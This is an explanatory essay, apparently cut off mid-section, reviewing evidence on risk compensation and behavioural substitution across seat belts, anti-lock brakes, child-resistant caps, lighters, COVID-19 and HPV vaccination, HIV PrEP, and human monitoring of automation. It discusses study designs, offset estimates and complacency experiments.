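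Simply comparing belt use and deaths across states is misleading because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. High belt use can therefore coincide with many deaths even if belts save lives and don't change how anyone drives. To address this, Cohen and Einav first compared each state with itself over time, then used only the changes in belt use caused by seat belt laws. The second step assumes that the date of a law is unrelated to the state's recent deaths. They argue that the date depended mostly on legislative agendas, and they found no significant link between earlier trends in deaths and the passage of a law.

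The table shows the estimated change in deaths per mile driven when belt use rises by 1%.

| Method | Car occupants | People outside the car |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | +0.11% | +0.16% |
| Each state compared with itself | −0.05% | −0.12% |
| Changes in belt use due to laws | −0.13% | −0.04% (not significant) |

In the simple comparison, belts appear to increase deaths among both occupants and pedestrians. Cohen and Einav think that earlier studies which found compensating behaviour in data on belt use made the mistake of relying on this comparison. With the better methods, belts benefit occupants, and the apparent harm to people outside the car disappears or becomes a benefit.

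However, the last estimate for people outside the car is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.28% to a rise of about 0.20%. About 35,000 occupants and 5,000 other people died each year. If the true figure is at the top of the range, and careless driving endangers people inside and outside cars in equal proportion, then more careless driving cancelled roughly two-thirds of the reduction in deaths that belts alone should have produced. At the central estimate, drivers became slightly more careful. The study is good evidence against a full offset, since total deaths clearly fell, but it can't exclude a moderate one.

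Cohen and Einav also estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, whereas the government expected 5,536. Taking the government's figure as the expected gain would give an offset share of 46% to 73%. Cohen and Einav instead attribute the gap to the government's use of belt-wearing rates among drivers in fatal crashes, which differ from the rates observed on the road. An offset share can therefore look large merely because the expected gain was overestimated.

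One result in the paper resembles risk compensation. In one version of the analysis, deaths among people outside the car were about 9% higher under laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a seat belt. The effect disappears in another version. Cohen and Einav doubt that compensation is the cause, but they do not explain the result. They also cite Asch and colleagues, who found that after New Jersey's belt law, deaths per accident fell but the number of accidents rose significantly. Cohen and Einav found no significant effect on accidents in 17 states, though they warn that accident counts depend on which crashes are reported to the police.

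Later research supports the finding that seat belt laws reduce occupant deaths. Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the original estimates, added 22 years of data and used a newer method that allows a law's effect to vary between states and over time. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, gives the updated estimate as 5 to 9% fewer occupant deaths under the more strictly enforced laws.

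Researchers in Canada observed drivers before and after Newfoundland began enforcing a seat belt law, and compared them with drivers in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Belt use rose from 16% to 77% in Newfoundland and hardly changed in Nova Scotia. The researchers measured speed, following distance, stopping at amber lights and left turns in front of oncoming traffic. These behaviours changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that drivers in Newfoundland slowed down on expressways. This design would have detected a large change in any of these four behaviours, even one that caused no deaths, but not changes in other behaviours.

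### Drivers with and without protection

Anti-lock brakes provide some of the best evidence for risk compensation. They stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can steer while braking hard. Researchers in Munich followed a taxi fleet for three years. Some of the cabs had anti-lock brakes, and the rest were identical except that they had ordinary brakes. The cabs with anti-lock brakes crashed slightly more often. Wilde concluded that their drivers took more risks because they relied on the brakes. Studies in Canada, Denmark and Germany also found that drivers with anti-lock brakes tended to go faster, follow more closely and brake later.

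Comparing similar cabs in one city removes many differences that complicate comparisons between states. Taxi drivers may still be unusual, since they can earn more by arriving sooner. Crash totals can also hide opposite effects. A 2004 study found that anti-lock brakes reduced collisions between vehicles by 18% but increased crashes in which a car left the road by 35%. If both figures are right, a fleet could show no overall improvement even though the brakes prevented many collisions. The additional crashes needn't all come from bolder driving.

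A driver can also feel anti-lock brakes working, which isn't true of a padded instrument panel, and Hedlund counted such visibility among the conditions for risk compensation. The brakes appear to help a great deal on motorcycles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2010 that models with anti-lock brakes were 37% less likely to be in a fatal crash, though riders who choose those models may already be more careful.

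Experiments that compare people with and without protection give mixed results. In a 1994 study, drivers went faster and less carefully when belted. In an experiment with bicycle helmets, adults who normally wore one rode more slowly without it, but wearing a helmet made no difference to the speed of those who normally didn't. The helmet result suggests that people may react more to losing a familiar protection than to gaining a new one. If so, an afternoon's study of people using a safeguard for the first time could find no effect, even if they would take more risks after a year of using it.

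Skydiving comes closer to a full offset than ordinary driving. Equipment has become far more reliable, yet the death rate per participant has stayed roughly constant, largely because skydivers have taken up high-performance parachutes that fly much faster. This would fit the model in which the offset depends on how much people still have to gain. A skydiver may want all the extra speed that better equipment allows, while a commuter who drives faster saves only a few minutes.

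### Risk homeostasis

Wilde thought that such results reflected a general law. In his theory, people keep returning to a target level of risk, which they set by weighing the expected benefits and drawbacks of risky and safe behaviour, such as the time saved by speeding or a discount for an accident-free year.

Ordinary risk compensation can offset any share of a safeguard's benefit. Wilde's theory predicts that in the long run the offset will be close to 100% for every safeguard that people notice and judge correctly, unless the safeguard changes their target level of risk. A better car or road would have no lasting effect on the accident rate, but a larger reward for avoiding accidents would. The theory also predicts that a sudden increase in perceived danger will reduce accidents only until people realise they are being more careful than necessary.

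Wilde's example of such a scare was Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to the right. Motor insurance claims fell by 40% and returned to normal over the next six weeks. Deaths also fell, but took up to two years to return to normal. This is good evidence that drivers respond to danger, but it doesn't show that they have a fixed target level of risk. Anyone would drive cautiously on the unfamiliar side of the road and relax after getting used to it.

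A simulator experiment from 1994 supports Wilde more directly. Higher speed limits and lower fines made participants drive faster without changing how often they crashed. Charging them more for each crash reduced the number of crashes but did not change how fast they drove. However, the only consequence participants faced for crashing in the simulator was the penalty set by the experimenter.

Most researchers reject the theory because the long-run record contradicts it. US traffic deaths per head of population fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012, and vehicle safety standards account for most of the reduction. Deaths per head reflect any offset from people driving more, which deaths per mile could have concealed. Later studies in several fields have also found compensation, but it generally offsets less than half of a safeguard's direct effect.

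Nobody can independently measure the target level of risk, so a defender could explain any result by saying that the target had changed too. Replying that it has fallen in this case would therefore not help predict the effect of the next safeguard.

### Medicine caps and careless storage

Most road studies concern risk compensation. The best-known product study concerns behavioural substitution, because the precaution that supposedly lapsed was an existing check by parents, who kept medicines away from small children. In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other drugs. The economist W. Kip Viscusi examined the results in a 1984 paper, *The Lulling Effect*.

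He argued that the caps would work only if children didn't get easier access to the bottles. Parents could undo the benefit by leaving a bottle within reach because they thought it was "childproof". FEE, a free-market foundation, quotes him as suggesting that they could also leave the cap off because it was hard to open. With the cap off, the safeguard itself stops working, which is worse than in the earlier examples, where the engineer reads less but the filter still runs.

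Viscusi found no significant effect of the caps on aspirin poisonings, but poisonings from other painkillers rose. Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*, a post on a political blog, reproduces his figures. These poisonings rose from 1.1 per 1,000 children under five in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980. After allowing for higher sales, Viscusi attributed 47% of the increase to an otherwise unexplained upward shift that began in 1972. He estimated 3,500 additional poisonings a year, which the blog wrongly reports as deaths.

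Viscusi connected aspirin caps with poisonings from other painkillers by supposing that parents can't easily take separate care with each medicine. A parent who locks the medicine cabinet protects a child from everything in it. If the parent stops locking it because the aspirin now has a safety cap, the other bottles lose that protection and gain nothing in return. In the accounting formula, the new safeguard's catch rate f is zero for those bottles, so any lapse in storage raises harm. An engineer who relied on a filter could create the same problem if she stopped noticing mistakes that the filter wasn't designed to catch.

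Viscusi thought it possible but unlikely that fully rational parents would behave this way. He believed instead that the caps had lulled them. He reported a similar pattern for prescription drugs and for cleaning and polishing products. The following year, in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, he again found no downward shift in poisonings from the products with caps. He acknowledged that he couldn't separate the precise contribution of the caps from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s.

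Other researchers found that the caps worked well. *Effect of Safety Packaging on Aspirin Ingestion by Children* compares the period before the rule with two to three years afterwards, and reports that ingestions fell by 45–55% for baby aspirin and 40–45% for other aspirin. In a study described in the Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996), Gregory Rodgers of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) credited the caps with a 45% fall in annual child deaths from swallowing prescription drugs, and with saving about 460 lives since 1974. CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* estimates that the caps saved about 700 lives when aspirin is included.

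The two sides disagree partly about what would have happened without the caps. By one count, aspirin ingestions by young children fell by 41% between 1972 and 1975. If they had already been falling by 16% a year, they would have fallen by the same amount over those three years without the caps. Viscusi looked for a break in the trend, whereas a before-and-after comparison would count the whole fall as an effect of the caps.

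Another complication in the comparison is that manufacturers limited packs of children's aspirin to 36 small tablets at almost the same time as the caps were introduced. A child who opened a pack could then swallow less, which may be why reported aspirin deaths fell by 63% in those years, much more than ingestions did. The smaller packs don't easily explain why ingestions of other aspirin fell almost as much as those of baby aspirin.

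CPSC's estimate is harder to dismiss as a continuing trend because its staff allowed for the general decline in accidental deaths among children and for changes in how much of each product people used. The agency was evaluating a rule that it enforced, so an outside estimate would be more convincing, but Viscusi's argument also has gaps. His correction for sales doesn't show whether the additional painkillers went to homes with small children. If more parents started reporting poisonings, the recorded rate would also have risen. Most importantly, he inferred from the poisonings that parents had become careless, without observing how they stored their medicines.

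The caps probably saved lives on balance. Some parents may well have become careless with other medicines, but the evidence that this made the rule harmful overall is weak. Some manufacturers have since added a flow restrictor, which still works when a parent forgets the cap. Scientific American's *Why a Safety Device That Can Stop Overdoses by Kids* describes it as a small plastic valve in the neck of a bottle that slows the release of liquid medicine.

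### Lighters: less care but fewer injuries

Cigarette lighters are a useful comparison because researchers asked parents about their precautions as well as counting injuries. Viscusi and Dalafave (2022), in *The Broad Impacts of Disposable Lighter Safety Regulations*, describe a 1990 field study in 200 households with young children. The manufacturer BIC paid for the study because it feared that child-resistant lighters might have the same result as the caps. In the study, 38% of the children could operate an ordinary lighter and 5% could operate the child-resistant one, a reduction of 87%.

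The parents did seem to relax after using the new lighters, with their concern for safety falling by 37%. More than 80% agreed that the lighters would give them peace of mind and make it less necessary to talk to their children about lighter safety. Nearly half thought parents would be less careful about where they put the lighters. Even so, the researchers projected a 50–85% reduction in injuries, because the mechanism was hard for a small child to operate.

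CPSC made such mechanisms compulsory in 1994. When it issued the rule, it warned parents not to become complacent and called the mechanism "merely a second line of defense". Viscusi and Dalafave used hospital emergency records from 1990 to 2019 to compare injuries to children under five with injuries to older people, and estimate that the rule reduced injuries to under-fives by 71%. If the expected reduction was the 87% from the household test, the offset share was about 18%. This figure is rough because some of the shortfall may come from old lighters that stayed in use.

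The estimate assumes that injuries to young children would otherwise have followed the same trend as injuries to older people. That is uncertain, because between 1990 and 1993 the rate for under-fives more than tripled while the adult rate rose by 38%. But the pattern fits the accounting formula. A mechanism that stops most children can offset a lot of careless storage, and parents can't leave it off as they can a bottle cap. Injuries among children aged 5 to 17 also fell, so the effect outside the target group was favourable.

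### Measuring accidents and measuring care

Researchers can study traffic deaths well because the records are good. The US database that Cohen and Einav used covers every fatal traffic accident in the country, and the dates of the laws are public. But deaths are weak evidence of whether people have stopped checking something. A driver who no longer looks over her shoulder because her car is safer may drive for years without an accident. Her carelessness affects the number of pedestrian and cyclist deaths only if she kills someone, and even then the count doesn't show whether she looked less or drove faster.

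More detailed accident data don't solve this, because police files contain only trips that ended in a crash and can't show how people drove on the others. A simulator lets researchers watch every glance and movement, but participants know nobody will get hurt, so they don't face the danger they would normally weigh against saving time.

Walker measured how closely some 2,500 vehicles in England passed a cyclist, and found that drivers left 8.5 cm less room when the cyclist wore a helmet. Olivier reanalysed the data and argued that the difference didn't affect safety, because vehicles still passed more than a metre away. Walker disagreed. The study measured drivers' behaviour on real roads, but its measurements can't show how many collisions the reduced distance causes.

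The lighter study came closest to measuring both the safeguard and parents' care around it. Researchers tested whether children could produce a flame, but relied on parents' own reports of how careful they had become.

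## Vaccination and HIV prevention: studies of people before and after protection

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers repeatedly asked people in large surveys whom they had met, which measured behaviour more directly than accident records do. Each person's protection began on a known date, but it is still hard to tell what caused a change in behaviour.

People who accept a vaccine differ from people who refuse it. Liu, Siegler and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of COVID-19 vaccination on change in contact*, surveyed 2,403 American adults four times between August 2020 and April 2022. In spring 2021, participants who had completed their first course of vaccine reported 8.6 contacts a day, and those still unvaccinated reported 10.8. Careful people had probably sought the vaccine first, so these figures alone don't show that vaccination makes people more careful. Desrichard, Moussaoui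 and Ofosu (2022), in *Reduction of Precautionary Behaviour following Vaccination against COVID-19*, found that for many precautions, Britons still unvaccinated in mid-2021 had already been the least careful in July 2020, months before anyone could get a vaccine.

Following the same people over time avoids that comparison, but governments were lifting restrictions in the months when people were getting vaccinated. In the American cohort, average contacts rose from 8.4 a day in the first survey to 14.7 in the last, with increases in almost every group. Nearly anyone would therefore seem less cautious after vaccination than before it, even if the vaccine had not changed their behaviour.

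A randomised trial would normally solve both problems, but vaccine trials are usually blinded, so participants don't know whether they got the vaccine or a dummy injection. Both groups should therefore behave alike. This makes blinded trials good at measuring a vaccine's biological effect, but the efficacy they report leaves out any change in behaviour that comes from knowing one is protected. An open trial, in which people know whether they are getting the protection immediately or later, could measure that change.

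### One's own dose and everyone else's

The largest study, *COVID-19 vaccination, risk-compensatory behaviours, and contacts in the UK* (Buckell, Jones and colleagues, 2023), used the UK's official infection survey, whose staff repeatedly visited randomly chosen households. It examined ten behaviours. Six were physical or socially distanced contacts with people of different ages outside the household. The other four were visiting other homes, having visitors, working outside the home and commuting by public transport.

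Buckell and colleagues' main analysis of individuals covers 161,309 adults aged 18 to 64 and about 1.84 million survey visits between October 2020 and September 2021. Everyone in it was eventually vaccinated, which keeps refusers out of the comparison. Because people of the same age got their first dose on different dates, the researchers could separate the effect of the dose from changes over time, which they modelled with a different curve for each region. They then compared each behaviour's rate of change 14 to 50 days before the dose with its rate of change in the weeks afterwards.

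Socialising was increasing throughout, and the dose made almost no difference. The chance of any physical contact with someone under 18 was rising by 4.8 percentage points per 100 days before the dose and by 4.7 in the two weeks after it. Between two and seven weeks after the dose, the clearest changes were towards caution. For example, visits to other people's homes grew more slowly than before.

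Physical contacts with adults rose briefly around the day of the dose, probably because some people counted the injection itself as a contact. Only 36% of people reported any physical contact in the week of their injection, although whoever gave it presumably touched all of them. Some people must have left out medical contacts or under-reported their contacts generally.

This is strong evidence against a quick individual response but weaker evidence against a slow one, because the comparison ends 50 days after the dose. The secure computers also had too little memory to run a model that compared each person only with themselves, so lasting differences between people may still have affected the result.

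People may also be cautious to protect someone else, so Buckell and colleagues looked at 7,626 unvaccinated adults who lived with someone over 65 or with a long-term illness. These adults changed their behaviour little when the last vulnerable person in their household got a first dose, though there was some evidence that they had more physical contact with under-18s.

In this analysis of 501,679 people aged 2 to 95 in England and Scotland, behaviour did change with the share of the *local population* that had received a first dose. As that share rose from 5% to 25%, physical contacts increased markedly, and the chance of touching someone over 70 from another household began to rise from almost zero, eventually reaching 10–15%. Over the whole rollout, the chance that a working person worked outside the home rose from 18% to 62%. The early increase came while the oldest people were getting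 vaccinated. By the time 10% of under-70s had received a dose, about 80% of over-70s had.

When Buckell and colleagues repeated the analysis for vaccinated people only, the early peak in contacts disappeared, which suggests that children and unvaccinated adults were responsible for it. The people who relaxed first were therefore largely people who had no direct protection from a vaccine. Relaxing may still have been reasonable, because many of them may have been keeping their distance to protect older people, who were now safer, and because a contact is less risky if the other person is less likely to be infectious.

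The effect of a region's vaccination rate is much harder to separate from the passage of time than the effect of a person's own vaccination, because everyone in a region faces the same rate on the same day. Buckell and colleagues relied on differences in how fast regions vaccinated and on short bursts of vaccination. In the first week of February 2021, for instance, coverage rose by 5%, faster than a gradual process such as pandemic fatigue would change. Their estimates held when they measured time in weeks or fortnights instead of days. However, once a model includes a flexible time curve for each region, little variation in the vaccination rate remains for estimating its effect, so the result depends on how sharply the curves can bend.

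Official advice is another possible confounder, since governments relaxed it partly because vaccination was going well. Buckell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish people who followed new guidance from people who judged the risk for themselves. Where a government dropped a rule because enough people had been vaccinated, the change was closer to planned replacement than to risk compensation. Some of this advice was not well considered, such as the Dutch health minister's suggestion that people could go partying a day after a single dose of the Janssen vaccine.

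### Why other COVID-19 studies disagree

Japan's vaccination rules allowed a cleaner test of the individual response. The government gave priority to people born on or before 1 April 1957. Someone born in March 1957 is much like someone born in April 1957, but was far more likely to have had two doses by July 2021. *Investigating the causal effects of COVID-19 vaccination* (Chen, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2024) used this difference in a *regression discontinuity* design, which compares people just on either side of an arbitrary cutoff.

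The share of people with two doses jumped by 47 percentage points at the line. If vaccination changes behaviour, behaviour should jump there too. The rule changed the vaccination status of only about 47 people in 100, so the effect of vaccination on those people is the jump in behaviour divided by 0.47. A 1-point drop in mask wearing at the line would mean that vaccination reduced mask wearing among them by about 2 points.

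Chen and colleagues found no significant change in any of 14 behaviours. The estimated effect on mask wearing was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 8. For avoiding going outside, the interval ran from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 26, so a moderate loss of caution remains possible. The findings also apply only to people of about 65, at a time when Tokyo was under a state of emergency and about 98% of people near that age wore masks.

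Comparing people on either side of the cutoff also can't detect a collective response, however large. People born in March and April 1957 saw the same news about the rollout. If both groups had relaxed equally because the country was getting vaccinated, the difference between them would still have been zero. Similarly, a company that gave a new filter to half its engineers and compared the two halves would miss any drop in care that both halves shared. Chen and colleagues cite a study of 107 countries in which people moved around more as vaccine coverage rose, and their own null result is compatible with that finding.

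Serisier, Beale and colleagues (2022), in *A case-crossover study of the effect of vaccination*, found that people in England and Wales had more contacts after their own first dose. They compared the behaviour of 1,154 people before vaccination and within 14 days of the first dose, during a national lockdown. The share reporting close contact with someone outside the household rose from 32% to 40%, and the share using non-essential shops or services rose from 6.4% to 8.7%. If the effect is real, contacts increased before the vaccine had time to work.

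Comparing people with themselves removes fixed differences such as personality, but everyone in this study had the same "before" week in early February and the same "after" week in early March, and infections were falling between the two. The study had no unvaccinated group to show how much contacts would have risen anyway, whereas Buckell and colleagues could use people vaccinated on many different dates. The vaccination appointment may also have counted as a close contact for some participants, though it can't explain the visits to shops. Nguyen and co-authors tracked members of the same cohort by satellite positioning and found that the distance they travelled grew no faster after vaccination, but these people knew they were being monitored.

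Desrichard and colleagues compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people, questioning 765 British adults in July 2020 and again in May and June 2021, after restrictions had begun to ease. The change in 14 precautions did not differ significantly by vaccination status. Nine precautions changed significantly among the fully vaccinated and five among the unvaccinated, but the vaccinated group was larger, so the same small change was easier to detect. People with two doses rated themselves 79% protected on average, compared with 41% for unvaccinated people. Feeling much safer evidently did not make the vaccinated group behave very differently. Wright, Steptoe and colleagues (2021), in *Do people reduce compliance with COVID-19 guidelines following vaccination?*, had already found that compliance in Britain rose between October 2020 and March 2021 whether or not people had been vaccinated.

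Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Health Behaviours among Travellers Regarding Risk Compensation Following COVID-19 Vaccination*, surveyed 602 travellers at a railway station in Taizhou, China, and found no risk compensation. The study adds little evidence because only 23 of the travellers were unvaccinated, so it could have detected only a very large difference between the groups. Vaccinated travellers also had to recall how often they had washed their hands before their first dose.

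The American cohort is the hardest to reconcile with the British results because both of its findings are the reverse of Buckell's. Liu and colleagues found that people who completed their vaccine course between two surveys increased their daily contacts by 1.93 more than people who stayed unvaccinated (confidence interval 0.27 to 3.59). They found no link between contacts and vaccination coverage in the participant's county.

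Timing may explain some of the difference. The American surveys were months apart and continued into 2022, so they could capture a slow response that a 50-day window would miss. They could also capture the effects of other events, such as a return to the office, which may have affected vaccinated people more because many of them had been staying at home. Without adjusting for age, politics, employment and other factors, the estimate falls to 1.11 contacts and is no longer significant. A county may be the wrong unit for measuring a collective response if people follow the national news. Together, the studies make a large and immediate response to one's own dose unlikely. A collective response is plausible but less firmly established.

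### How much extra contact would cancel a vaccine's benefit

Ioannidis (2021), in *Benefit of COVID-19 vaccination accounting for potential risk compensation*, calculated how far exposure would have to rise before a vaccinated person was no safer than before. Let A be the chance of infection without the vaccine, E the vaccine's efficacy and X the factor by which exposure rises. The model assumes that the vaccine makes a share E of people completely immune and does nothing for the rest. Each extra unit of exposure gives an unprotected person another chance A of infection, so a vaccinated person's risk is

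(1 − E)(1 − (1 − A)^X).

Setting this equal to A and solving for X gives the break-even exposure. When infection is rare, this is close to 1/(1 − E), which is the accounting formula again. If a safeguard lets through a fifth of the harm, exposure can rise fivefold before it cancels the benefit.

The table applies the formula to three levels of infection risk.

| Vaccine efficacy | Break-even exposure, 3% risk | 10% risk | 30% risk |
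|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 60% | 2.6 times | 2.7 times | 3.9 times |
| 80% | 5.3 times | 6.6 times | none |
| 95% | 30 times | none | none |

"None" means that no amount of exposure could cancel the benefit. If the vaccine makes 95% of people immune, at most 5% can catch the disease, which is still better than 10%. This assumes that immunity is absolute. Ioannidis warns that if heavy exposure can overcome immunity, a smaller increase in exposure than the table shows would cancel the benefit. If the vaccine also makes infections milder, it would take a larger increase to cancel the protection against death.

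The increases that researchers have attributed to a person's own dose are far below most of these thresholds. The 1.93 extra contacts in the American study are about 20% of the average when vaccines became widely available. If every contact carries the same risk and infection is rare, a 20% rise gives an offset share of about 13% for a vaccine with 60% efficacy and about 1% for one with 95%.

However, the thresholds apply only to vaccinated people. Contacts also rose among the unvaccinated, and Liu and colleagues estimate that, with a vaccine that halves the risk of infection, the virus would have spread more easily after the rollout than during the distancing of 2020, but less easily than with neither vaccines nor distancing. Much of the increase over 2020 came from the general return to social life, so it can't all be attributed to the vaccine.

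### HPV vaccination and sexual behaviour

Human papillomavirus (HPV) is a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer. Vaccination programmes offer girls the vaccine before most of them are sexually active, and some critics have feared that this would encourage them to start having sex earlier or take more sexual risks.

The evidence mostly contradicts the idea that HPV vaccination increases sexual activity. *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes*, a Cochrane review, concludes with moderate certainty that it probably doesn't, judging by rates of other sexually transmitted infections. Those rates don't depend on what teenagers admit to, but diagnoses are rare enough that some of the studies are very imprecise. In one cohort of girls vaccinated at 11 or 12, the chlamydia rate was 0.68 times that of unvaccinated girls, with a confidence interval from 0.06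 to 7.71. Brouwer, Delinger and colleagues (2019), in *HPV vaccination has not increased sexual activity or accelerated sexual debut*, reached a similar conclusion for American men and women of college age.

The results were more mixed in a Dutch study, *Changes in (risk) behavior and HPV knowledge among Dutch girls*, which followed girls aged 16 and 17 for two years. Vaccinated girls were slightly more likely to be sexually active but had slightly fewer partners, and their odds of using a condom with a steady partner were 29% lower. The vaccine may not have caused the lower condom use, because vaccinated girls were also more likely to use contraceptives, and girls who take the pill have one less reason to use condoms.

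*Human Papillomavirus (HPV) Vaccination and Adolescent Girls' Knowledge and Sexuality*, a study from Uganda, notes that the vaccine could encourage earlier sex only if girls believed it protected against sexually transmitted infections in general. The critics' argument also assumes that fear of infection was holding girls back, but in this study their perception of sexual risk didn't predict when they intended to start having sex. If girls weren't delaying sex because they feared cervical cancer, reducing that fear wouldn't lead them to start earlier.

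### HIV medication and condoms

Condoms are one precaution against HIV. Another is pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), medication that HIV-negative people take to avoid infection. *Individual HIV Risk versus Population Impact of Risk Compensation*, a modelling paper, describes PrEP as highly effective and asks whether it will replace condoms or supplement them. A man who decides with his doctor to rely on PrEP instead of condoms to prevent HIV is making a planned replacement. If he also stops using condoms with partners who may have syphilis, without considering that risk, the loss of protection against syphilis is behavioural substitution.

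Condom use does seem to fall among some PrEP users. *Low use of condom and high STI incidence* describes 110 PrEP users at a Madrid clinic over two years, nearly all of them men who have sex with men. They used condoms less, but their number of partners and recreational drug use stayed stable. They had very high rates of other sexually transmitted infections, particularly rectal gonorrhoea and chlamydia. The study had no comparison group, though, and the clinic's regular testing finds infections that would otherwise go unnoticed. Condomless sex among American men who have sex with men had also been increasing since the early 2000s, before PrEP existed, so a before-and-after comparison would overestimate PrEP's effect.

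The PROUD trial in England, which McCormack and colleagues published in 2016, randomly assigned 544 men who have sex with men to start PrEP immediately or after a year. Three men in the immediate group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the delayed group, a reduction of 86% in the infection rate. Because the men knew which group they were in and could change their behaviour in response, that figure includes the effect of any risk compensation. Some of the men on PrEP appeared to take more sexual risks, but the trial detected no difference between the groups in other sexually transmitted infections.

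Changes in condom use after people start PrEP vary between groups. According to *HIV pre‐exposure prophylaxis for female sex workers*, condom use among men fell mainly in those who were already having sex without condoms or taking other high risks. Female sex workers tend to regard PrEP as a backup for when a condom fails or a client refuses one, and the limited data gave no evidence that they were using condoms less. *Increased condom use among key populations using oral PrEP in Kenya* (Manguro, Musau and colleagues, 2022) reports a rise. *HIV Preventive Measures' Adoption Among Men Who Have Sex With Men* found only one study in West and Central Africa that measured combined use of PrEP and condoms. In that study, men used both correctly in 30% of sexual encounters and neither correctly in 11%.

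Whether HIV risk rises or falls depends on how well PrEP works compared with the condoms it displaces. *When are declines in condom use while using PrEP a concern?* (Grant, Mukandavire and colleagues, 2017) models this trade-off for sex workers in Johannesburg. The table shows a simpler example with invented numbers, which assumes that condoms block 90% of transmission of every infection when used and that PrEP works only against HIV. The risk per sexual act with no protection is set at 100.

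| PrEP's protection against HIV | Acts with a condom | HIV risk | Risk of other infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | 28 | 28 |
| 90% | 80% | 2.8 | 28 |
| 90% | 40% | 6.4 | 64 |
| 90% | 0% | 10 | 100 |
| 50% | 0% | 50 | 100 |

If condom use halves, PrEP users lose about 14% of the expected reduction in HIV risk, and their risk of other infections more than doubles. Even if they give up condoms altogether, their HIV risk stays below its old level as long as PrEP stops more than 72% of transmission, the share condoms stopped before. PrEP could stop less than that for someone who often forgets the pills, so giving up condoms could raise their risk of HIV as well as other infections.

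If we counted only HIV infections, the third row would look like a success with a small offset. That would be accurate for HIV, but it would leave out the increase in everything else that condoms had been preventing. Likewise, counting dangerous commands wouldn't show whether an engineer had stopped noticing when a coding agent misunderstood its task.

Modelling cited in *HIV pre‐exposure prophylaxis for female sex workers* suggests that regular testing could limit the spread of other infections among men on PrEP, even if they use condoms less, because doctors would find and treat cases sooner. But a woman who uses condoms less would also need another form of contraception to prevent unintended pregnancy.

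## Experiments and clinical studies in which a second check is added

In an inspection experiment, the researchers know where every fault is and can count how many each person finds. If some participants have a second check to rely on and others work alone, the difference between the two groups' counts is a fairly direct measure of behavioural substitution.

### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

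In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. One group worked alone. The other inspected boards that a robot arm appeared to have checked first, with red marks around the faults it had found. The researchers had scripted these marks. Every fault was marked in the first three quarters of the session, but in the last quarter five of the 24 faults were unmarked.

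Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five faults, or 85%. Students working after the robot found 3.3, or 66%. The reported p-value is 0.029, but this seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The drop is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish it firmly.

Even so, the robot helped. Students working alone found about 80% of all faults. Assuming the students working with the robot left its correct marks in place, they and the robot together found about 93% in the last quarter. They would have found 97% if they had searched as well as the students working alone, so the offset share was a little under 25%.

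The drop didn't show up in the measures of effort. Each picture was blurred except inside a small window that the participant moved over it, so the software could record how much of each board people looked at and for how long. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each board on average and spent equally long on it. Both also said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. Approval times might reveal that engineers are approving an agent's commands without checking them, but similar records would not have revealed the drop in this study.

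### Looking without seeing

Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students looked at the faults without taking them in. They cite an earlier experiment in which people working with an automated assistant opened the information that would have revealed its error, missed the error anyway, and afterwards did not know what the information had been. In another study, most airline pilots looked at the display that shows the autopilot's current mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

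Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attributes automation complacency to how people divide their attention. People with several things to do give less attention to the task a machine is handling and more to the tasks nobody else will do. In a 1993 flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman and co-authors, participants who flew by hand while monitoring an automatic system caught about a third of its failures when its reliability was constant and about four-fifths when its reliability varied. When monitoring was their only task, they missed few failures. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not remove it.

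Competing tasks can't explain the circuit-board result, because the students had only one task. Three flawless quarters may have been enough to make them less careful. Competing tasks aren't the whole explanation elsewhere either. In a simulated chemical plant, people checked much less when a reliable colleague had inspected first, but they didn't put the effort they saved into another task that was theirs alone. They did less overall, as one would expect from social loafing.

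### Two people watching one machine

Domeinski, Manzey and colleagues were among the first to test social loafing in people who monitor an automatic system. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* reports a later experiment in which 46 people ran a simulated plant with three simultaneous tasks, including monitoring an automated process. Some worked alone, while others learned that a second crew member was monitoring the same process. Those with a partner cross-checked the automation less and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. The effect was smaller in a third group, who also had a partner but expected feedback on their individual monitoring.

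In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people who shared the monitoring and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' findings combined, these pairs did no better than one person. When participants expected individual feedback, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person.

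A second person can improve detection even if each partner catches 25% fewer failures than someone working alone. Suppose a person working alone catches 60% of failures and each member of a pair catches only 45%. If the partners miss failures independently, together they catch about 70%. Under the same assumptions, a pair does worse than one person only if that person catches more than 89% of failures alone. Either the people working alone in this experiment were very good, or the partners tended to miss the same failures, or the experiment was too small to detect a modest gain.

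### Whether the second person sees the first person's work

In many jobs, the second check comes after the first. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested this arrangement in two experiments that imitated mammogram (breast X-ray) reading. In each experiment, about 60 people searched noisy grey images for the letter E, with the letter F as a decoy. Only a tenth of the images contained an E, and a coloured frame warned people who took too long. Some people worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair.

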